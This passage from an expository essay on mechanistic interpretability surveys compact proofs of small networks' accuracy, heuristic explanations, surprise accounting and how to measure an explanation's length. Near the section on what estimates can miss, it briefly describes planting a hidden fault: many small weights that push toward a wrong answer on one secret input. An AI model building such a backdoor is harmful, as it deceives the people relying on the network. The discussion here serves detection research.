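It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. Part of this gap comes from how C counts mixed sequences. If the network fails on 50, 49, 49, 20, then C also counts 50, 49, 3, 20 as wrong, although the network may well get it right.

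The researchers trained another 604 networks on longer sequences, with K equal to 5, 10 or 20, and some with 128 possible tokens instead of 64. With 64 tokens, the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, and computing the bounds takes less than two minutes. By their count, a brute-force proof for K = 20 would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Because that is too many to run, the researchers could only estimate the true accuracy of these networks from samples, at about 99.5%.

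### One calculation for thousands of inputs

To run in less than cubic time, C can no longer check every combination of largest, last and other token. If attention depends on token size, as in the explanation, then tokens well below the largest should get little of it, and their exact values shouldn't matter. C therefore treats these tokens as a group and assumes only that each is at least some gap g below the largest.

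Suppose the largest token is 50, the last is 20 and g is 5. If 50 appears once, it can be in any of three positions, and the two remaining tokens can each be any number from 0 to 45. One calculation then covers 3 × 46² = 6,348 sequences.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Say that the largest token's attention score is at least 5 higher than each of the other three. The largest token then gets a share of attention of at least

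1 / (1 + 3e^−5) ≈ 0.980.

We also need to know what the tokens do with their shares. Let the largest token's own list put the right answer at least 10 ahead of every wrong one, which is the copying margin. Let the other tokens' lists put a wrong answer at most 20 ahead of the right one, which is the worst-case interference. Leaving out positions and the direct path, the right answer ends up ahead by at least

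0.980 × 10 − 0.020 × 20 ≈ 9.4.

Because this is above zero, C certifies every sequence in the group at once.

If the largest token's score leads by only 1, its guaranteed share falls to 1 / (1 + 3e^−1), or about 0.475. The same calculation then gives 0.475 × 10 − 0.525 × 20 ≈ −5.7, so the certificate fails. With these margins, it needs a lead of about 1.8. The network may still be right, because the interference figure of 20 assumes that all the smaller tokens favour the same wrong answer, each as strongly as any token could. If they favoured it by only 5 on a particular sequence, the right answer would still win by about 2.1. C discards this information so that it can handle thousands of sequences together.

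The real calculation has the same form, with added terms for positions and the direct path. In one closely studied network, the copying margin is usually at least 7, the worst interference is typically about 43, and the attention score rises by about 1.2 per step. With these figures and without the added terms, the largest number must exceed the others by at least 3. The gaps in the actual proof are typically between 1 and 5. The proof counts any sequence with a smaller token inside the gap as wrong, which excludes about 6.9% of sequences for this network.

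The proof contains a finished table with a suitable gap for each case, and C only has to check that these gaps work. The most obvious search for them takes longer than brute force, but the search is not part of the proof.

C also saves steps by bounding different parts of the network separately, which can greatly lower the guaranteed accuracy when the parts depend on the same variable. Suppose that, as the last token changes, one quantity rises from 0 to 10 while another falls in step from 0 to −10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. The "mean+diff" trick reduces this error by splitting one quantity into an average that varies with the shared variable and a small remainder. C combines the average with the other quantity exactly and uses the worst case only for the remainder. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without noticeably increasing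 the length.

### Low-rank attention

The remaining proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the token receiving it. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token that could receive attention. If the last token made no difference, every row would be the same and the table would have rank one. The trained networks' tables are close to rank one, since the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the second largest is about 13.

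C can therefore use the strongest direction exactly and bound everything else, without multiplying out the matrices that make up the table. A similar shortcut works for the direct path. The table below gives the results for K = 4, where v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the width of the network (32). The guaranteed accuracy is averaged over the 151 networks, and the values in the last two columns are rounded to the nearest power of two.

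| Proof | How its cost grows | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) × kd | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
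| Both low-rank | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 61.0% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Cheapest attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| Cheapest attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

On these figures, the low-rank proofs give weaker guarantees than the ordinary sub-cubic proof and are no shorter. The shortcut does reduce the computation for the attention part from the order of v²d to vd² or even vd. But Gross and colleagues found no fast way to verify copying, so C still has to multiply out that table, and the v²d term remains in every row. They connect this to a gap in their understanding, since they don't know how the network copies 64 different tokens through only 32 dimensions.

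The bound falls so far in the last two rows because a worst-case proof has to cover the case where small leftover errors in several matrices combine in the most damaging way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the study. ARC's response to it, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proposes heuristic explanations in place of formal proofs.

None of the proofs is quite complete, because the theorems concern exact real numbers and a computer rounds its results. The researchers leave the effect of rounding to later work and expect existing methods to handle it.

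### Measuring the understanding in a proof

The table shows only some of the study's 102 proof strategies. Two are the brute-force and cubic proofs. The other 100 are sub-cubic and combine ten ways of limiting the leftover attention errors with five ways of handling the direct path, each with or without the mean+diff trick.

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding each proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values that must be computed because the explanation does not account for them. The brute-force proof computes 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof needs three 64 by 64 tables, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two 64 by 4 tables for the effects of position. These contain 12,800 values, or roughly 2^14.

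Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, which seems about right. A proof has to compute whatever its explanation does not explain, so its length and the number of unexplained dimensions are bound to be somewhat related. The pattern also comes mostly from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest, and it disappears among the sub-cubic proofs in the table. The sub-cubic proof with low-rank attention has half as many unexplained dimensions as the ordinary sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations.

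The evidence on faithfulness is more direct, because it holds the explanation and the method of proof fixed and varies the network. "Attention depends only on size" is truer of some of the 151 networks than of others. The ratio between the first and second singular values of the attention table measures how true it is, and the average ratio is about 620. Where the ratio is higher, the guaranteed accuracy tends to be a larger share of the true accuracy. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line is

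tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

and it accounts for 41% of the variation between networks (R² = 0.41). A network whose ratio is one standard deviation above the average, or 130 higher, gets a bound that is tighter by about 2.6 percentage points. This is a modest effect, but it also appeared in the networks for longer sequences and the larger vocabulary, with R² between 0.22 and 0.42.

So a compact proof can show that an explanation fits one network slightly less well than another, even when both networks get nearly every answer right. Measuring fidelity on inputs by accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them.

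Researchers can also learn about a network from proofs. Replacing the direct path's contribution with its average over all last tokens has little effect on the bound, so this contribution barely depends on the last token. Similarly, if subtracting an average from the leftover attention errors tightens the bound, those errors must still have some structure in common. Gross and colleagues concede, however, that their proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight into the networks. The main explanation had already come from ordinary interpretability methods.

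Some benefits of the proofs don't depend on the explanation being new. C processes the inputs in groups, so it can bound accuracy when some sequences are more common than others by weighting the groups differently. The bound may be poor if the common sequences belong to groups that C handles crudely. With small changes, most of the theorems could also give upper bounds on accuracy.

### The length–tightness frontier

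We can plot each proof by its length and its tightness. The length–tightness frontier is the set of known proofs that no other known proof beats on both measures. The proof with low-rank attention is not on the frontier, because the sub-cubic proof is both shorter and tighter.

Shorter proofs on this frontier give looser bounds by definition, since a shorter proof with a tighter bound would remove the longer one from the frontier. The study measures the size of this tradeoff. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof makes the proof at least 30,000 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Moving from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic one makes it about 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how much tightness one is willing to give up for a shorter proof, which the method does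 not specify.

However, a longer proof is not always tighter. A better explanation, or a better way of using it, can make a proof tighter at the same length, as the mean+diff trick does, or both tighter and shorter. For example, when the attention and the direct path are both low-rank, the simplest way to bound the leftover errors uses only their singular values. The resulting proof takes about 2^22 operations and guarantees an accuracy of 0.0003%. That is about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, so it probably certifies little more than the 64 sequences that repeat one number four times. A method that uses the matrix entries takes about 2^21 operations and guarantees 61.0%.

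A short proof with a loose bound may therefore be on the frontier, with a bound that is loose because the proof leaves out detail, or it may just be a poor proof. The bound alone doesn't show which. We know that a 28.3% guarantee is low because of the proof, since testing the networks on every input gives an accuracy of 99.92%. For a network too large to test this way, the same guarantee could mean that the network often fails, that the explanation is wrong, or that the explanation is right but the mathematics for using it is too crude.

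The difference between moving along the frontier and improving on it also explains why more faithful understanding goes with tighter bounds within each class of proof, while more understanding goes with looser bounds across all the strategies together. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use the most understanding also compress the network most, and further compression loosens the bound unless it is lossless. Understanding tightens the bound at each proof length, but the researchers used it mainly to write shorter proofs, which have looser bounds.

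## Why proofs become loose, and what can replace worst-case bounds

An explanation of a network always leaves something out, and a proof based on it has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing. If the missing part follows a pattern, a researcher can find it and tighten the bound, as the mean+diff trick did for the networks that pick the largest number. Often, though, the missing part consists of many small deviations in the weights with no apparent pattern. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to compact proofs.

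### How small errors add up

Suppose a network's score for the right answer is ahead by 1 before counting 1,024 small contributions that the explanation leaves out. Each contribution is either +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the input. If all were negative, they would reduce the lead by 10.24, so a proof that uses only their sizes can't certify the answer. But if the signs are random and independent, the chance that all are negative is 1 in 2^1,024. Most of the contributions cancel, so their total is typically about 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32, and the network gets only about one input in 1,100 wrong.

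A proof could add up the actual errors instead of assuming the worst case. This takes little compute for one input, but doing it for every input is brute force.

Adding layers makes the problem worse. Suppose that each of the 1,024 units in a layer has an error of this kind, and that a unit in the next layer adds them up with weights of +1/32 or −1/32. The typical error is still 0.32, because random signs cancel here too, but the worst case grows to 1,024 × 10.24 / 32, or about 328. Each further layer like this multiplies the worst case by 32 without changing the typical error.

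Gross and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their networks, whose matrix of attention scores is the product of four other matrices. They separated the strongest patterns in each of the four, which a proof can handle exactly, from the rest, and looked at how much the rest could change the difference between two scores in the same row. The last column of the table converts their figures into steps in token value, based on a token one higher scoring about 7 more in these units.

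| How to bound the leftover | Largest difference in a row | Steps in token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and read off the answer | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them out, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Use the total size of the entries in each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is about a quarter of a step, too small to matter much. The last method takes the least computation, but its bound allows an error of 390 steps, which makes it useless because tokens only run from 0 to 63. Using the individual matrix entries, as in the low-rank proofs, gives a much better bound. But Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, studying the network more closely would not help.

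### Testing rival explanations of the same networks

Bounds can still be tight enough to help researchers choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that are given two permutations of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing both in order. Five objects have 120 permutations, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs.

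Two explanations of such networks already existed. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets and treats all members of a coset alike. One coset, for example, contains all permutations that send a particular object to a particular place.

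Wu and colleagues found that the neurons fit both descriptions, but that neither explained how the neurons work together. In their own explanation, the network has learned a small set of points in space, and each permutation shuffles these points among themselves. The simplest set for five objects has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of points, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. In an ideal circuit, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so testing the circuit on one pair of input permutations tests it on all 14,400.

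Trained networks only approximate this ideal, so the proof has to allow for the difference:

1. Build the ideal network that the explanation describes.
2. Run it once to find how far ahead the right answer is.
3. For each input, bound how far the trained network's scores can be from the ideal ones.
4. Count the input as correct if the lead is larger than this distance.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which were right on every input. Checking a network by brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, and the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The new proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but its average guarantee was only 50.4%, because most of the bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. In the example that Wu and colleagues plot, the ideal network scored the right answer highest, but the margin was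 always smaller than the amount by which the trained network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.

They then inspected the networks for which their own proof had failed. Many did not fit the explanation, because some pairs of points had no neuron or because a quantity that should have been the same for every pair varied. In the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs led them to this difference, which examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed, because all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier explanations describe.

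However, a bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues think that the coset explanation is partly right and that they may have made needlessly harsh assumptions when using it in their proof. They therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a loose one as only weak evidence against it.

Interventions had the opposite weakness, since their results could support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by intervening on their networks, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, and the results still seemed to support it.

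### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied compact proofs to a layer of neurons, which the networks that pick the largest number do not have. Its network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59. For each of a few frequencies k, the network represents a number a as a point on a circle at angle k × a. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2 (or directly opposite). To find the sum, the network needs the direction k(a + b), so its 512 neurons must double the angle. Earlier researchers knew that the neurons did this only from running them on every input.

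Yip and colleagues worked out how they do it. Each neuron responds most strongly to a particular angle, set by its phase φ, and its effect on the output has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions to the score of a candidate answer c therefore approximates an integral,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

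where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve, as in a first calculus lesson.

This interpretation lets us bound the error quickly. ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first term is linear and easy to summarise, so the bound covers the second. The slope of the resulting curve never exceeds 2, so the curve can differ from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from that neuron's phase. The bound is the sum of these amounts, plus a small allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. Computing it takes one pass through the neurons, and it holds for every choice of a, b and c.

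| Frequency k | Actual error, relative to the integral | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The bounds are below 100%, so they are informative, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual error. Yip and colleagues also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. The integral was a close description for 82% of the frequencies in these networks, and for those frequencies the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These figures concern one step of the computation and do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

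The bounds are loose because they add up errors as if none of them cancelled. The estimate counts too much area where the neurons' rectangles crowd together and too little where they are sparse. Neighbouring errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to calculate by how much.

Another apparent error turned out to follow a pattern. The scores from a frequency hardly weaken when the points for a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, even though their average is then at the centre and has no direction. A formula that includes the expected weakening explains 86% of the variation in the scores, while a simpler one without it explains 98%. The scores stay strong because most neurons also respond slightly to twice their main frequency, and these small responses, which would have been easy to dismiss as noise, favour the right answer where the main mechanism fails.

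### Presuming independence

ARC, which funded the first study of compact proofs, thinks that such guarantees will not work for large networks, because it is usually hard to prove that a pattern does not exist. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although people expect it because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than the others.

ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. Its heuristic explanations presume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and they produce a best estimate instead of a bound. In the invented case with 1,024 errors, the estimated accuracy is about 99.9%. A later discovery can overturn this estimate, though it couldn't overturn a valid proof. If someone notices that 512 of the errors are negative on every input, the estimated accuracy drops to almost zero, because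 those errors alone reduce the lead from 1 to −4.12 and the others typically change it by only 0.23.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper by ARC researchers, sets out the problem of making such reasoning precise. Introducing an interview with co-author Mark Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope that this work could help define mathematically when something strange is happening inside a network, which might warn of dangerous behaviour.

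Interpretability researchers already make this presumption informally. For example, they might find that a neuron that detects curves in images feeds into a later curve detector, and conclude that the first helps the second to work. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first one's effect. In practice, researchers assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation of a network that picks the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

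### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, at one bit for each yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way. The second term is −log₂ of the probability the explanation assigns to what happened. The two terms correspond to proof length and tightness, but they can be added because both are in bits, as in a two-part code.

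ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final gate combines the halves. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

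A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. If one of the eight inputs passes through a NOT gate on its way into one half, it enters the other half directly. Further along, the NOT gates are in the same places in both halves. Checking this takes 15 comparisons, so it adds 15 bits to the explanation. It implies that the halves tend to disagree. If their outputs have correlation ρ, the last gate outputs TRUE with probability

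¾ − ρ/4.

Corresponding signals start with a correlation ρ of −1. If we presume that the AND and OR gates are unrelated, ρ halves at each of the three gate layers and ends at −0.125, which gives a probability of 0.78125.

But wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Checking the seven pairs adds 7 bits. By the standard rules of logic, one half is then the negation of the other, so ρ is −1 and the circuit always outputs TRUE.

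| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation amounts to a proof. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. It becomes useful only together with the other gates, so a search that kept only patterns with a clear immediate saving could miss the full explanation.

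In surprise accounting, an explanation must derive the result from the gates. A two-part code for the outputs could instead encode them as "always TRUE" in a few bits, but that only restates what needs explaining.

How much detail is worth adding for accuracy still depends on the number of inputs. If only 40 of the 256 inputs mattered, citing the last gate alone would give a total of 17.6 bits, less than the 23 bits of the complete explanation. The complete explanation has the lower total only when there are more than 53 inputs to account for.

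ARC also proposes testing whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. ARC made this circuit by generating one half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two with an OR gate, so it knows that any further pattern would be a coincidence.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Trained networks are much harder than the circuit. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each. ARC has focused on the ones that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

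The smallest of these has 10 weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that change between six regions of the input space. In four regions, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ ensure that the answer is right. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches tests of the network. The calculation took a few operations, while estimating the rate this precisely from random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

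This explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions accounts for 4, and the two near-equalities account for 11 each. ARC thinks training plausibly applied this much selection, and so considers the network fully understood.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC again worked region by region, using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as random sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

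The third network has 432 weights in 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Extending this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99%, but ARC still can't turn what it knows about the trained network into a good estimate of that network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated neurons. Leftover errors are therefore a problem even without worst-case assumptions about them.

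Random sampling is also hard to beat. Running this network on 10,000 random inputs estimates its accuracy with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about a network's structure, an estimate based on that structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. It says that doing this for the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough.

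### What an estimate can miss

Heuristic estimates avoid the main drawback of a proof, which is that it must allow for coincidences that are almost impossible. But their accuracy depends on finding the patterns in a network's weights, and training can select for patterns that nobody has noticed. For example, an estimate that treated the second frequencies in the modular addition network as noise would probably have understated the network's reliability.

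A missed pattern could also hide a fault. Someone might train a network so that many small weights, harmless on ordinary inputs, all push towards the wrong answer on one secret input. An estimate that assumed independence would miss this, whereas a proof could not certify that input as correct. ARC expects that it will need to fit its explanations during training, so that they account for how training shaped the weights, including any deliberate faults, but it has not yet shown that this works.

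Sampling can reveal a bad estimate of ordinary accuracy, but it also makes the estimate less necessary. Heuristic estimates would be most valuable for failures too rare to find by sampling, such as those on one in a billion inputs, and ARC names rare events as one of its intended applications. Wrong estimates would also be hardest to detect for these failures, because sampling can't check them.

The choice between proofs and estimates also affects how detailed an explanation needs to be. In the invented case, a proof that treats the missing errors as worst-case can leave out at most 99 of the 1,024, even if the errors it includes cancel exactly, because 100 errors of 0.01 could eliminate the lead of 1. A heuristic explanation can leave out all 1,024 and still estimate the accuracy correctly, provided that their signs are independent. Requiring worst-case guarantees can therefore force an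 explanation to include details that together hardly ever change the answer.

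## What should count as the length of an explanation

The right grain for an explanation depends not only on whether it has to support a guarantee but also on what counts as length. Description length counts bits and compact proofs count operations, while someone who calls an explanation simple may only mean that it is easy to understand. At least four quantities are involved:

- Statement length: the bits needed to write the explanation down.
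- Checking cost: the computation needed to confirm what it implies about the network.
- Residual: the bits needed to correct whatever it gets wrong.
- Human effort: the work a person has to do to understand it.

### Brute force is short and slow

For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, the brute-force method of running every input can be stated in a few lines of code and leaves no residual to correct. But checking it takes about 2^47 operations, the most of any method that Gross and colleagues studied.

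Human effort is harder to judge. The instruction is easy to understand, but someone who follows it learns only how often the network is right, not how it works.

There is no agreed unit for human effort. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use a two-part code whose first part is an explanation in terms people understand. They call the complexity of an explanation subjective, because it depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and ability to compute. To compare explanations automatically, they replace this subjective complexity with an upper bound calculated from the network's structure, without a human reader. They also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct every component it covers, within a tolerance. Otherwise one could describe any component as "a mathematical function", which is short and true but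 useless.

### Entities, bits and programs

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, conciseness is its length in bits given some background theory, and complexity, in their narrow sense, is its Kolmogorov complexity.

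These measures can rank explanations differently. The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder measures parsimony, while the code lengths that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed measure conciseness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider parsimony the weakest of the three measures because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very complicated entity counts the same as a very simple one.

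Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a full record of a network's computation on an input the straightforward explanation. Such records can be long but have low Kolmogorov complexity. For the network that adds three digits, the records for all 1,000 inputs would contain the results of about 20,000 operations, but a program that regenerates them needs only the twelve weights and a few lines of code. For a network with billions of weights, both the length and the Kolmogorov complexity would be high, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge the straightforward explanation accurate but not good.

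The checking cost of a compact proof, which they also count as simplicity, is none of these three kinds, and they regard the right measure for interpretability as an open question. One of their other virtues does combine simplicity with accuracy. An explanation E is "hard to vary" if no small change to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability it gives to the data and k(E) is a chosen measure of its complexity. With logarithms to base 2 and k in bits, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, so it also shares that code's dependence on the amount of data.

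I find their argument that simplicity is evidence of truth more helpful for choosing between rival theories than for choosing how coarse an explanation should be, because a correct list of a network's weights is as true as a correct one-line algorithm.

### Levin's price for time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a way to combine statement length with computation. As *Algorithmic information theory* gives it, the Levin complexity of a string x is

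Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x },

where p is a program of ℓ(p) bits that prints x on a universal computer U. Doubling a program's running time therefore costs as much as making the program one bit longer.

This rate comes from Levin's universal search, which looks for a program that solves a problem without knowing anything about where to look. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share 2^−ℓ(p) of the time, so shorter programs run faster. A 20-bit program that needs about 1,000 steps then finishes after roughly 2^20 × 2^10 = 2^30 steps of the whole search. Its Levin complexity, Kt, is the logarithm of that time, 30. Kt is computable, unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, but the constants hidden in the search time make the search impractical in this form.

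Using Kt to compare explanations assumes that an explanation should be measured by how long a blind search would take to find it. But a reader who already has an explanation doesn't need to search, and Gross and colleagues don't count the search for a proof as part of the proof's length. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that Levin's search also needs a fast way to verify each candidate, but in interpretability, verification can take most of the time.

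The logarithm also gives running time very little weight. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work from about 2^47 operations to 2^25, which saves 22 bits. That is less than three characters of ordinary computer code, and far less than it takes to state the cubic method. Even for sequences of 20 numbers, where brute force would take about 2^148 operations, the saving is only about 118 bits, or fewer than fifteen characters. Under Kt, a brute-force computation that nobody could ever finish would therefore score better than a cubic proof that takes less than two minutes.

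People who value compact proofs must be giving time more weight than this. They could add a fixed number of bits to the length for each operation, or limit computation, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues do in their definition of epiplexity. Either way, somebody has to choose the number of bits or the limit.

### Any algorithm in any network

Measuring an explanation's length also requires deciding what belongs to its statement. An explanation such as "form the partial sum S, then add c" needs an alignment map, a rule for which network states count as which values of S. If the map's length isn't counted, an explanation can look short because most of the description is in the map.

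Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this can go. They prove that, if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
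3. For every layer and every possible output, there are some activations that would produce that output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers interventions that copy in values the network would produce on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. These are the interventions researchers normally use.

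The proof works because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them. After an intervention, the map has to turn the changed variables back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Uncountably many activations lead to each output, and there are only countably many interventions, so the map can assign unused activations to every case. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network supplies only a label for each input and a way of producing each output.

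The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried it. They trained maps on some interventions and tested them on others, measuring how often the network's output matched the algorithm's. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, it matched algorithms that compare the vectors in a pair much less often in the third layer than in earlier layers, but non-linear maps removed this decline. Even with random weights, the network matched one of these algorithms on over 80% of interventions under the most complex map.

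The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector. Every type of map scored around 50% on it, even after training on 1.28 million interventions. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, the map matched over 99% of them, so it had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 cases but not to learn the general rule.

The other main test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses that order to choose one. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm perfectly matched models of all sizes when their weights were still random. The 410-million model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map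 achieved a nearly perfect match at every stage. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that were not used to train it, the random 410-million-parameter model no longer matched. The trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. Testing on new kinds of input therefore catches some false matches, but Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how new the inputs should be. They also describe a remaining dilemma, which is that linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, while unrestricted maps can match anything.

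### Charging for the map

Description length can fix this by counting the bits in the map. In the adding network, the map for the partial sum is a short formula, S = h₁ + h₂. A scrambled network could instead give each of the 1,000 inputs an arbitrary pattern of activations and look up the answer in a later layer. No formula gives S in that network, so the map has to list its value for every pattern. At an average of 4.03 bits each, the list takes about 4,030 bits, not counting the rules for setting S to a new value. Listing the 1,000 outputs directly takes about 4,360 bits. The partial-sum algorithm is equally short for both networks, but once we include the map, it explains the adding network in a few symbols, while for the scrambled network it saves almost nothing over listing the outputs.

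The Pythia results fit this pattern. Early in training, only the more complex maps matched the 410-million-parameter model, but by the end, maps with one or two layers were enough. Counting the map towards the explanation's length would therefore favour the algorithm more as the network learned the task.

Current tests of causal abstraction don't penalize complexity in the map from low-level to high-level variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure does not rule out maps made complicated enough to pass. Using a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable helps, as does intervening on several variables at once, but the paper leaves parsimony to future work.

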